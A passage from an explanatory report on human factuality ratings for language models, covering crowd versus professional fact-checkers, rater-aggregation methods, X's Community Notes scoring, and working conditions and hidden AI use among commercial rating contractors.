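Shared errors do more damage, because voting makes them worse. Suppose that on four fifths of the items each rater is right 87.5% of the time, and that the remaining fifth are misleading, so each rater is right only 25% of the time. The average is still 75%. The majority is now right on 98.4% of the ordinary items but on only 10.4% of the misleading ones:

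0.8 × 98.4% + 0.2 × 10.4% ≈ 80.8%

This is close to Google DeepMind's figure, but other mixtures of items would give the same result. With hundreds of raters, the vote would be right on nearly all the ordinary items and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones, so its accuracy would settle at 80%, slightly lower than with five raters.

### Two studies with different verdicts

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) judged crowds favourably in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Facebook gave them articles that its systems had selected, mainly because they were widely shared, looked likely to be false, or concerned civic topics or health. They used 207 that made a factual claim in the headline or opening lines. Mechanical Turk workers read only the headline and opening lines, spent about 36 seconds on each article and rated it on seven scales. The researchers then averaged the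 seven ratings. Three freelance fact-checkers researched every article, spending up to half an hour on each in the initial trial.

The researchers compared the crowd with professionals by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. The fact-checkers' scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. A politically balanced crowd of eight that also saw the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly lower. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66. A crowd of ten cost about 90 cents an article.

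That comparison somewhat favors the crowd. The average of three fact-checkers' scores is less noisy than one fact-checker's scores, so the crowd's scores tend to correlate with it more strongly. If the crowd agrees equally well with each of the three, a correlation of 0.66 with their average corresponds to roughly 0.57 with a single fact-checker, which is below the 0.62 the fact-checkers had with each other.

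*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found that crowds performed worse than professionals. The researchers selected popular new articles from left-leaning, right-leaning and politically unclear websites known for publishing false stories. Ordinary Americans and professional fact-checkers judged each article within 72 hours of publication. Six professionals judged each article, and the researchers formed crowds of up to 25 people from the public's answers, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?* (2021), a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study.

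| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 207 selected by Facebook's systems | 135 popular articles from low-quality sites |
| Age of articles | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| Raters | 1,128 in total, each judging 20 articles | About 90 for each article |
| What the raters saw | Headline and opening lines, with the publisher's name for half of them | Full article |
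| Crowd sizes | 8 to 26 in the main results | 1 to 25 |
| Benchmark of truth | Average score of three fact-checkers | Most common verdict of the fact-checkers |
| Crowd's result | Correlation of 0.58 (8 raters) to 0.66 (22 raters) | Right on less than 63% of articles |
| Professionals' result | Correlation of 0.62 with each other | 72.8% agreement with their colleagues' most common verdict |

In Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021), Godel's team suggested three reasons for the different results. Their articles all came from low-quality sites, whereas Facebook's also included mainstream ones, which the team's unpublished work suggested are easier for ordinary people to judge. Their stories were also new, and fact-checkers and other outlets had often not yet examined them. Finally, their raters read whole articles instead of headlines, which also affects how well people judge stories.

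The two teams also measured different things. A crowd's scores can correlate well with fact-checkers' scores if they put articles in roughly the right order, even if they are all too generous, while Godel and colleagues required a correct verdict. But this explains only part of the difference. When Allen and colleagues turned the scores of 26 raters into verdicts of "true" or "not true", the crowd was right on 82.6% of the articles where the fact-checkers agreed unanimously and on 74.2% of the others. Even the lower figure is well above 63%, so Facebook's articles were probably easier to judge too.

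Two machine-learning methods for combining the answers of Godel's crowds did slightly better than simple voting, reaching 68% against 69.4% for a professional on the same articles, but most such methods did no better than voting. The fresh stories are the more worrying case for a developer, because a model's answer to an unusual question may also contain claims that nobody has checked before.

### How far professionals agree with one another

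Both studies treated professionals' verdicts as the truth, although the professionals often disagreed. Allen and colleagues' three fact-checkers gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on 49.3% of the articles, and all three gave different verdicts on 8.7%. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.38. They agreed less on political articles (average correlation 0.56) than on others (0.69). Carelessness was not the main cause, since the fact-checkers gave considered reasons for their different views when the researchers had them discuss disagreements during a trial.

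Allen and colleagues cite similar results for well-known organisations, including a correlation of 0.66 between the ratings of FactCheck.org and PolitiFact. By contrast, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) write in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that fact-checkers from different organisations typically agree closely. This difference may arise because fact-checking organisations usually publish verdicts on specific statements they have chosen, while Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers had to judge whatever articles Facebook's systems had selected.

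*Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, 2020) found that journalism experts and science experts used different criteria to judge credibility. How closely a crowd agrees with experts can therefore depend on which experts the researcher hires.

Disagreement among professionals also limits the score any crowd can get. In Godel and colleagues' study, one professional matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time, so a crowd at 63% was about ten points behind a professional. Even a crowd that knew the truth about every article would lose points wherever most of the professionals were wrong.

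### Rating more than truth

Raters may disagree about an article because they weigh different faults in it. For example, a politician can quote a correct figure but leave out the one that matters, and a rater with a single scale must then decide whether the statement is "half true" or "mostly true".

In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) gave raters separate scales for these faults. Mechanical Turk workers judged 180 statements, mostly by politicians. The American site PolitiFact had already checked 120 of them, and the Australian Broadcasting Corporation had checked the other 60. For each statement, the workers used a special search engine to find evidence and gave the URL of the page they relied on. They rated the statement's overall truthfulness, along with its correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness and informativeness,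 and the speaker's trustworthiness.

The workers' overall ratings agreed well with the experts' verdicts, and Soprano and colleagues concluded that the seven extra scales captured independent information. Allen and colleagues' raters also used seven scales, but their answers were so similar across scales that the average correlation between any two must have been nearly 0.8. These raters had read only a headline and a few lines, which gave them little basis for distinguishing qualities such as accuracy and bias. The choice of scales also matters, since a sentence can easily be comprehensible and false.

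Separate scales could help a developer tell a false answer from a one-sided or vague one, but they require seven more ratings per statement. Adding levels to a single scale is less useful. Soprano and colleagues describe earlier work on the same statements, in which the crowd agreed closely with the experts once the researchers merged neighbouring levels such as "mostly true" and "true". The workers could tell true from false but could not reliably place a statement on a six-level scale.

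### Searching alone or reading the same links

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) tested whether looking for evidence improves a crowd's judgement, which neither Allen's nor Godel's team had done. They used about 370 articles from both teams' collections and randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of three conditions. Some only opened the article, others also had to search for evidence and submit the best link, and the rest reviewed up to four links that the searchers had submitted. In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article from 1 (not misleading) to 7 (false or extremely misleading).

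Four journalists who had done their own research rated the same articles. The researchers set one journalist aside and measured how well the crowd's average rating predicted that journalist's rating. They then tested the average rating of one, two or three of the other journalists in the same way. The table gives the number of crowd raters, rounded up, needed to predict the rating as well as one, two or three journalists did.

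| | No research | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among raters (1 = perfect) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| One rater's correlation with a journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

Eight raters who did no research could match one journalist, which supports Allen and colleagues' conclusion on a fairer test. Eight raters who did research could match two journalists, but even 54 raters who did none could not.

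Raters who read the same links agreed with each other most, but in large groups they predicted the journalists' ratings less well than raters who had searched separately. Resnick and colleagues suspect that the shared links led them to make the same mistakes. Shared links worked about as well as searching when each article had one rater, but with five raters, searching separately was better in 98.4% of the researchers' random samples of articles. In projects such as Niwa and colleagues', where all three raters of a claim read the same pages, the second and third raters may therefore add less than they would by searching separately.

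Part of the searchers' advantage could also come from selection, since the workers who qualified to search may have been more conscientious. About 41% of the workers assigned to do no research passed the qualifying test, compared with 28% of those assigned to search. Searching made the task more complex, so more people gave up or failed a quiz on the instructions.

Resnick and colleagues explain the limits of pooling by dividing a rating into three parts:

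rating = truth + group offset + individual noise

The group offset is the error that a whole group makes on an article, because of its politics or because its members lack the same knowledge. Averaging removes individual noise and leaves the group offset where it was. A standard formula predicts the correlation between the averages of two groups of k raters from r, the correlation between two single raters:

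k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The ratings of two individual searchers had a correlation of 0.47, so those of two groups of 18 should reach 0.94, which matches the measured value. A second group of 18 would therefore give almost the same answers as the first. However, the correlation between such a group and a journalist was only 0.74. Journalists' ratings are also noisy, with a correlation of 0.65 between two journalists, so even a group that matched the average journalist rating exactly would reach only about 0.81 (the square root of 0.65). The remaining gap is mostly group offset, and hiring more raters of the same kind would not close it.

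### Political and cognitive biases

In Resnick and colleagues' study, four liberals were enough to match one journalist without doing research, but 18 conservatives were not. With research, it took three liberals or six conservatives. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings of political articles from Facebook rose from 0.69 without research to 0.81 with it. For non-political articles, it was already 0.90.

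Allen and colleagues likewise found that Democrats agreed with fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles. These results don't establish that conservatives were more biased. Resnick and colleagues point out that the groups may have differed in knowledge, and that journalists may share some of the liberals' bias, in which case agreement with journalists would partly reflect shared politics.

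Researchers often balance a crowd politically, hoping that opposite biases will cancel out. This works when the biases are about equally strong, and only for the division the researcher has balanced. For example, the members of a crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans can still all believe the same myth about nutrition.

Choosing raters by ability has done little to improve large crowds. In Allen and colleagues' study, people who knew more about politics, or who scored higher on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, agreed with fact-checkers more. But a crowd of 26 such people did not do significantly better than a mixed crowd of the same size, because averaging had already removed most of the noise that weaker raters add. Selecting raters did roughly halve the number needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other. Godel and colleagues' best simple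 crowds were made up of people who knew a lot about politics, but they reached only 64%.

*In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano's doctoral thesis (2023, revised 2025), reports that non-experts' judgements often match those of experts, and that the quality of non-experts' judgements depends on the timing of the task and the worker's experience. The thesis also reviews the cognitive biases that may affect fact-checking, proposes countermeasures and tests some of the biases in experiments with crowd workers. Cognitive biases are systematic errors that come from mental shortcuts and can affect people of any political view. Soprano argues that these shortcuts save effort but interfere with objective judgement, and that models trained on biased ratings can reproduce the errors.

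Averaging ratings cancels raters' errors only when the errors go in opposite directions. If half of the raters score a statement one step too high and half score it one step too low, the average is right. But if confident wording leads all of them to score it too high, as Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggests it can, the average is too high as well. Soprano and colleagues describe a small comparison on documents about vaccines in which crowd workers gave higher ratings than experts, so an average of the workers' ratings would still be too high.

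### Weighting raters by their error rates

A majority vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing any correct answers. As *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) explains, their method infers reliability from how raters agree with their peers. It alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out as formulas:

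1. Use the current estimates of the raters' error rates to calculate the probability of each possible label for each claim.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each rater's error rates and how common each label is.

The program repeats the steps until the numbers stop changing. For a claim that is either true or false, the first step compares two products:

support for "true" = share of claims that are true × how often each rater gives the label they chose when a claim is true

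support for "false" = share of claims that are false × how often each rater gives the label they chose when a claim is false

The probability of "true" is the first product divided by the sum of both.

Suppose raters A, B and C label the same 100 claims. All three agree on 50, A alone disagrees with the other two on 10, B alone on 20, and C alone on 20. For simplicity, assume that true and false claims are equally common and that each rater is as accurate on true claims as on false ones.

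The calculation starts from the majority vote, which A matched on 90 claims and B and C on 80 each. On the 10 claims where A disagrees, the odds in favour of B and C are (0.8 / 0.2)² to 0.9 / 0.1, or 16 to 9. This gives a probability of 64% that B and C are right. In the second step, each of those claims therefore counts as 0.64 of a correct answer for both B and C, and 0.36 for A. The table shows how the estimates change.

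| | A's accuracy | B's and C's accuracy | Probability that B and C are right when A disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (majority vote) | 90.0% | 80.0% | 64% |
| After one update | 89.3% | 76.1% | 55% |
| After two updates | 89.6% | 74.9% | 51% |
| After three updates | 90.1% | 74.4% | 48% |
| Final values | 94.7% | 72.4% | 28% |

The method sides with A on all 10 claims where B and C both disagreed with A. B and C gave the same label on only 60 claims, but each matched A on 70. If the raters' mistakes are independent, the best explanation is that A is usually right and B and C make many separate errors.

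The full model also estimates separate error rates for true and false claims, whereas a majority vote gives both labels equal weight. This helps when raters accept too many claims as true. If a rater labels 95% of true claims "true", but also 50% of false ones, they are less than twice as likely to label a true claim "true" as a false one, but ten times as likely to label a false claim "false" as a true one.

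*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a labelling task with three labels per item. When no simulated rater was worse than chance, the Dawid–Skene method recovered 88.7% of the correct labels and majority voting recovered 85.4%. In another version, where raters' errors depended on the true category, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% and majority voting recovered 79.4%. This kind of simulation favours Dawid–Skene because the simulated raters make their mistakes independently.

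Real raters often share errors. If B and C had both relied on the same mistaken web page, they would have agreed more often, and the method would have rated them as more skilled. It would then have given A less weight on the claims where A was right. A project can guard against this by including items with known answers, which measure accuracy without relying on the other raters.

The method also assumes that a rater is equally good at judging every kind of claim. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares it with majority voting in two situations. The method does better when most raters answer at random, because it can pick out the few who know the answers. It does worse when there are two types of item and some raters are expert in only one, because it gives those raters too much weight on the other type. A project that mixes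 medical and legal claims could have this problem and might do better to treat the subjects separately.

The full model has to estimate two error rates for each rater when there are two possible labels, and six with the usual three factuality labels. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often fits chance patterns on small datasets. A crowd worker who labels only 20 claims provides far too little data for six reliable estimates, so the simpler version with one error rate per rater is safer in that case.

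An extension called GLAD allows for difficult items. It gives each rater an ability α and each item an easiness β:

probability that the rater is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × β))

A rater with an ability of 1.5 is right 95% of the time on an item with an easiness of 2, but only 57% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. An easiness near zero describes items on which people guess. A misleading item, on which abler raters do worse, would need a negative easiness. But ratings alone can't distinguish a misleading false item from an easy true one, because most able raters call both true.

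### Agreement between people who usually disagree

In Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This makes it harder for a group that shares a political bias to get a note displayed simply by outnumbering other raters.

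The scoring program predicts each rating with this formula, as Chuai and colleagues describe:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is the helpfulness of the note itself. f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the program works out from past ratings. The product of f_u and f_n is positive when the rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note counts as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40, counts as not helpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower, and needs more ratings if i_n is between those values.

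In a simple example, raters score two notes on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). μ is 0.3, every rater has average generosity, and the raters fall into two camps at +1 and −1. The first note averages 0.95 from the +1 camp and 0.15 from the −1 camp. The formula fits these ratings with i_n = 0.25 and f_n = 0.4, so X does not display the note. The second note averages 0.75 from both camps, which gives i_n = 0.45 and f_n = 0, so X displays it.

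If 90% of the raters came from the first camp, the first note would have the higher average rating, 0.87 against 0.75, but its i_n would still be 0.25. The real program also penalises large values when it fits the formula, five times as heavily for helpfulness and generosity as for viewpoints. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as possible and counts only the remainder towards the note's helpfulness.

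Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes and 35 million ratings from late 2022 to July 2024, and found that only 10.0% of the notes had passed this test and been displayed on X. Of those, 30.2% later lost their helpful status and disappeared, because the program keeps updating each note's score as new ratings arrive. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear than notes on posts about science or the economy.

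Displaying a note seems to renew disagreement among raters. The number of ratings rose by 39.3% as soon as a note appeared, and by 89.5% for notes that later disappeared. Ratings became more favourable from people with views similar to the note writer's and less favourable from those with opposing views. When Chuai and colleagues recalculated the scores without the opposing raters' ratings, the largest increases were for notes that had disappeared.

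The researchers conclude that notes disappear more because of polarised rating than because of poor quality. This is plausible, partly because opposing raters were especially negative about notes that cited high-quality websites. But leaving out a note's critics will usually raise its score whether or not the critics are right, and the researchers did not fact-check the notes. They also could not tell sincere disagreement from organised attempts to remove a note.

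Another weak point is that X measures viewpoints on only one dimension. It does this "to avoid overfitting", as *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes, and expects to add more dimensions as the data grow. If raters also divide along a second line, such as nationality, both political camps could approve a note that still reflects the view of one country. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes a two-stage calculation instead, which predicted the next week's ratings with a 28% lower median error. Better predictions of ratings don't necessarily mean that X would display more accurate notes.

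Popularity would be a poor substitute for this kind of scoring. Weibo, a Chinese social network with a similar programme, reviews notes centrally instead of relying on raters. *No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.068) between the quality of Weibo's notes and the likes, comments and reposts they received.

A developer could use the same formula for ratings of model answers on contested subjects, but would have to adapt it. Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is closer to a preference judgement than to a factuality label, and two opposing camps can both approve of a note that repeats a common misconception. The formula also needs a lot of data. The displayed notes in Chuai and colleagues' study had about 183 ratings each, from people whose viewpoints the program could estimate from their other ratings. Three raters per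 claim, as in Niwa and colleagues' project, would be far too few.

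## What commercial rating work is like in practice

Most of the raters described so far worked for researchers, who chose the working conditions and published them. Companies that develop language models buy many more ratings, usually through contractors, and disclose little about the work. Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, according to an estimate in The Nation (2025) from someone who works with some of the raters.

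Outsiders know about commercial rating work mainly from leaked documents, interviews and a union survey. Many of the workers spoke anonymously. Their testimony can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is or how much it changes a model.

### Project Lily

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media described Project Lily, for which OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. The project's aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents, real prompts and a person who works with them.

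The contractors see a conversation without the username, sometimes with a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, they first summarise in one sentence what the user wanted. They then compare four replies, note at least three ways the replies meet or miss the expected behaviour, and score each reply from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve).

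Factual accuracy has little effect on that score. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, although they look more closely at medical, legal and financial replies that give no sources. A reply with a plausible but wrong date could therefore earn a 7. Tom's Hardware infers that other teams probably check facts separately.

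One contractor in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour, but a reviewer quoted in the same coverage called the work "very rote" and said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves.

### Time limits and pay

Most raters who have described their work earn far less. For the report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a branch of the US union Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Some rated AI answers, and others judged search results or moderated content. The respondents' median pay was $15 an hour. The two groups recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, so the figures describe the respondents, not the industry as a whole.

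Sixty-nine percent of the respondents had to meet an average time per task, and more than half of these said it was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker who checks facts all day has five minutes per task. The Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (Bansal, 2025) reports similar accounts from ten current and former raters at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. One of them initially had 30 minutes to read, fact-check and rate a response of about 500 words, but later had only 15.

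Wang and colleagues' answers contained about one claim for every ten words, so a 500-word response might contain 50. A rater with fifteen minutes would have 18 seconds for each claim, even if reading the response took no time. The raters in Niwa and colleagues' project needed three minutes per claim, with the web pages already in front of them.

A rater with 15 minutes therefore has to choose which claims to check. Suppose she has time for five of the 50 and assumes the rest are true. If one claim is false and nothing in its wording suggests so, she will miss it 90% of the time. With 30 minutes she could check ten claims and would still miss it 80% of the time. A rater who can guess which claims are likely to be false will do better.

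Raters can lose pay by working carefully. A worker at the contractor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task is paid for only five. At a rate of $14 an hour, that person effectively earns $7 an hour. A former worker on the platform Outlier said that on some projects a task expires at the time limit and the worker earns nothing for it.

These rules penalise raters most on claims that need a long search. A rater who loses money by searching may guess "supported" after the first page, or choose "not enough information" without looking. The label then depends on the time limit as well as the evidence.

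More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skip tasks or pass them on because they don't have enough time. If raters skip long or difficult answers more often, and nobody else rates those answers, the model will look more accurate than it is.

The union survey and the Guardian interviews did not test any labels, so they can't show how large these effects are. Resnick and colleagues' raters predicted journalists' scores somewhat better when they searched for evidence, but that experiment did not vary the time limit or the pay.

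### Unclear instructions and unfamiliar subjects

Only 14% of respondents to the union survey found the standards for staying in good standing at their job completely clear. That question covered how employers judge workers, but several people also complained about task instructions. A fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of bad work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover the range of responses to be rated.

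Such a target is only as reliable as the employer's gold labels. If the instructions allow two readings of a case, raters can meet the target by learning which one the employer prefers, even if the other is better.

Under Chiang and Lee's stricter rating rule, raters approved a much smaller share of Llama's facts. If a commercial project changed its guidelines this much halfway through, its staff could mistake the effect of the new rule for a change in the model.

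At GlobalLogic, two raters judge some of the responses and meet if their ratings differ. One worker told Bansal that in practice the more domineering rater "bullied the other into changing their answers". Discussion can help. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* reports that it revealed errors one of the researchers had missed. But if a rater gives way to pressure, agreement rises and the label may get worse. A developer who keeps only the final ratings can't tell whether a rater changed an answer to correct an error or because of pressure.

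Raters also receive questions on subjects they know nothing about. In December 2024, Google told contractors working on its Gemini model that raters could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise, even on healthcare. Instead, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. One rater told Bansal that he recently had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he knew neither subject. A writer with less than a week of training had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer.

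Android Authority reports that Google defended the policy by pointing to the many factors on which it wants feedback. This is a fair defence of style and format ratings, since a rater can see that an answer is badly organised without knowing any astrophysics. It is a weaker defence of accuracy ratings, because if the developer ignores the rater's note, a rating of the part that was easy to judge is treated as a rating of the whole answer. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, even a PhD-level rater was less accurate on a neighbouring branch of the same field.

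In the union survey, 46% of respondents said they received tasks at least several times a week that they weren't adequately trained for, and another 37% said this happened at least once a month. The survey's summary gives the share who "regularly" receive such tasks as 87%, which appears to include everyone who did not answer "never".

Google told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many sources it uses to measure its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a wrong rating would make Google misjudge how accurate Gemini is, but would not train the model to repeat the mistake. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, rate replies to improve them.

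### Contractors who use AI or choose at random

A week after the first report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described the rules for OpenAI's contractors. Cox obtained further documents and interviewed three contractors from several projects. According to one document, some of these projects can include more than 10,000 people. Contractors must not use AI for their ratings. Those who review other contractors' work must not use it either, even to translate text or correct their grammar.

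Reviewers also may not use AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, chatbot-like punctuation such as too many dashes, and work submitted suspiciously fast. They are supposed to judge the overall pattern and not tell contractors which signs raised suspicion, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

Two of the three contractors said people had lost work for using AI, and one said it happens "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared an apparent termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, a company that supplies raters. Mercor replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

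The dismissals don't show how many contractors use AI. Pasting in a chatbot's critique leaves plenty of clues, but a contractor who gets only the score from a chatbot and writes the critique personally leaves few. Reviewers who judge by punctuation may also suspect contractors who use dashes in their own writing.

Not every project discourages AI use. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that when raters did not know something, they were supposed to ask Gemini instead of spending an hour on their own research. This is one rater's account, but if it is accurate, some ratings of Google's AI were based on answers from Gemini, Google's own model.

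A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, admitted to Cox that they pay no attention and choose at random, or deliberately pick the worst answer. According to the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people rate answers too.

The contractor may be right about preference judgements. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and one rater in ten chooses at random. Raters overall then pick the better answer 77% of the time, so a developer with many ratings can still identify it.

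Random factuality labels do more harm because false claims are rare. Suppose 5% of claims are false, nine raters in ten label every claim correctly, and the tenth chooses "true" or "false" at random:

share of claims marked false = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

The measured error rate nearly doubles, and half of the claims marked false are true. Known-answer items would expose such a rater fairly quickly. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption for this example, and a single confession is not enough to estimate the real share.

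### How often crowd workers use AI

Researchers have measured AI use on the open marketplaces, where they can record what workers do. The table gives the main estimates.

| Study | Period | Platform and task | Sample | Share with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | 46 summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | 168 summaries | 33–35% |
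| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk, privacy survey | 49 people | Over 80% |
| Xu and Malkin | July–August 2025 | Prolific, privacy survey | 50 people | Under 10% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | December 2022 – February 2026 | Prolific, all kinds of study | 712,930 submissions | 1.0% |

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract. They then checked the 46 summaries with a program they had trained to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The program classified 21 of them as machine-written, or 15 under a stricter threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could plausibly have been between 20% and 61%. The task also suits a chatbot unusually well, because a worker can paste in the abstract and copy out the result.

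The July study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), also tested ways to discourage AI use. Asking workers directly not to use it and showing the abstract as an image reduced its estimated prevalence from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use, only 11 admitted it. The machine-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords than the human ones but were much more similar to one another.

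Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI-written answers to open questions, mainly by recording typing and pasting. They had no independent proof of whether a person or AI wrote each answer, but detection errors would not easily explain such a large gap between the two platforms. When they asked 50 other Prolific workers not to use AI, they detected no AI use.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau et al., 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies they had completed, rather than guessing from the text. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, only 1% of submissions involved it, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those.

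About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which are the closest to factuality labels, but Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text. Workers were paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions banned AI.

The 1% figure may be too low for fact-checking. Sehgal and colleagues observed only ChatGPT use, while three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and checking facts takes a long time. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raised the figure. The submissions were for research studies, so the result can't be applied to Mercor's or GlobalLogic's projects.

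### What hidden AI use does to a label

A chatbot's help does not necessarily make a label worse. Huang and colleagues' specialists became more accurate after they saw an automated checker's evidence. But they knew where the advice came from and had to compare the reasons for both verdicts. A hurried rater may just copy the chatbot's answer. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* found that language models were worse substitutes for human raters in fact-checking than in rating films.

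Hidden use also undermines the vote. Suppose three raters each miss 30% of false claims, and their mistakes are independent. A majority then misses 21.6% of them:

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216

If two of the three raters copy the same chatbot, the developer pays for three opinions but gets at most two distinct ones, and the majority always follows the chatbot. The majority therefore misses the same share of false claims as the chatbot, whether that is 10% or 30%. The two raters agree perfectly in both cases.

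The problem is worse if the chatbot is closely related to the model that wrote the answer, because both may have learned the same falsehood. A developer who tests an automated checker against labels made with AI help may unknowingly be comparing one language model with another. The studies of AI use in crowd work counted how often workers used AI, but did not compare truth labels made with and without it.

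## Human raters compared with automated fact-checkers

Many developers now use automated checkers because they cost far less than human raters. To show that a checker's labels can be trusted, developers compare them with human labels. The two usually differ on a large share of the claims, so the result of the comparison depends on who decides which label was right, and on what evidence.

### SAFE

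In 2024 Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Long-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced a checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). A language model does the work in four steps:

1. It splits the answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense on its own.
3. It drops facts that have nothing to do with the question.
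4. For each remaining fact, it writes search queries, reads the Google results and decides whether they support the fact.

In the invented answer about the Eiffel Tower, SAFE would turn "was the tallest structure in the world until 1950" into a full sentence about the tower. It might then search for a list of the world's tallest structures, find the Chrysler Building and reject the claim.

The DeepMind team tested SAFE on biographies that raters had already labelled for Min and colleagues' FActScore. SAFE gave the same label as the raters on 72% of 16,011 facts. The team then checked a random 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right on 76, the raters right on 19 and neither right on the other five. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, about a twentieth of the $4 that Min and colleagues had paid. Later work often shortens the result, as when *MAD-Fact* (2025) describes SAFE as outperforming crowdsourced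 human annotators.

If the 100 disagreements were typical, SAFE was right and the raters wrong on about 21% of all the facts (76% of 28%), while the raters were right and SAFE wrong on about 5%. That would make SAFE about 16 percentage points more accurate than the raters. Nobody rechecked the 72% of facts on which both gave the same label, so the accuracy of each is unknown, but shared mistakes would not change the gap between them.

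The comparison has weaknesses, though. SAFE's developers settled the disagreements themselves using Google Search, as SAFE did, but the raters had been told to use only Wikipedia. If a newspaper confirmed a fact that was missing from Wikipedia, a rater who marked it "not supported" was counted as wrong despite following the instructions.

When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 unsupported facts, they found support for three elsewhere on the web. The raters marked roughly 43% of all facts as unsupported, so if a tenth of those were true, the difference in sources would explain about four of the 28 percentage points of disagreement. This rough estimate rests on only three facts, but it suggests that SAFE's advantage did not come mainly from its sources.

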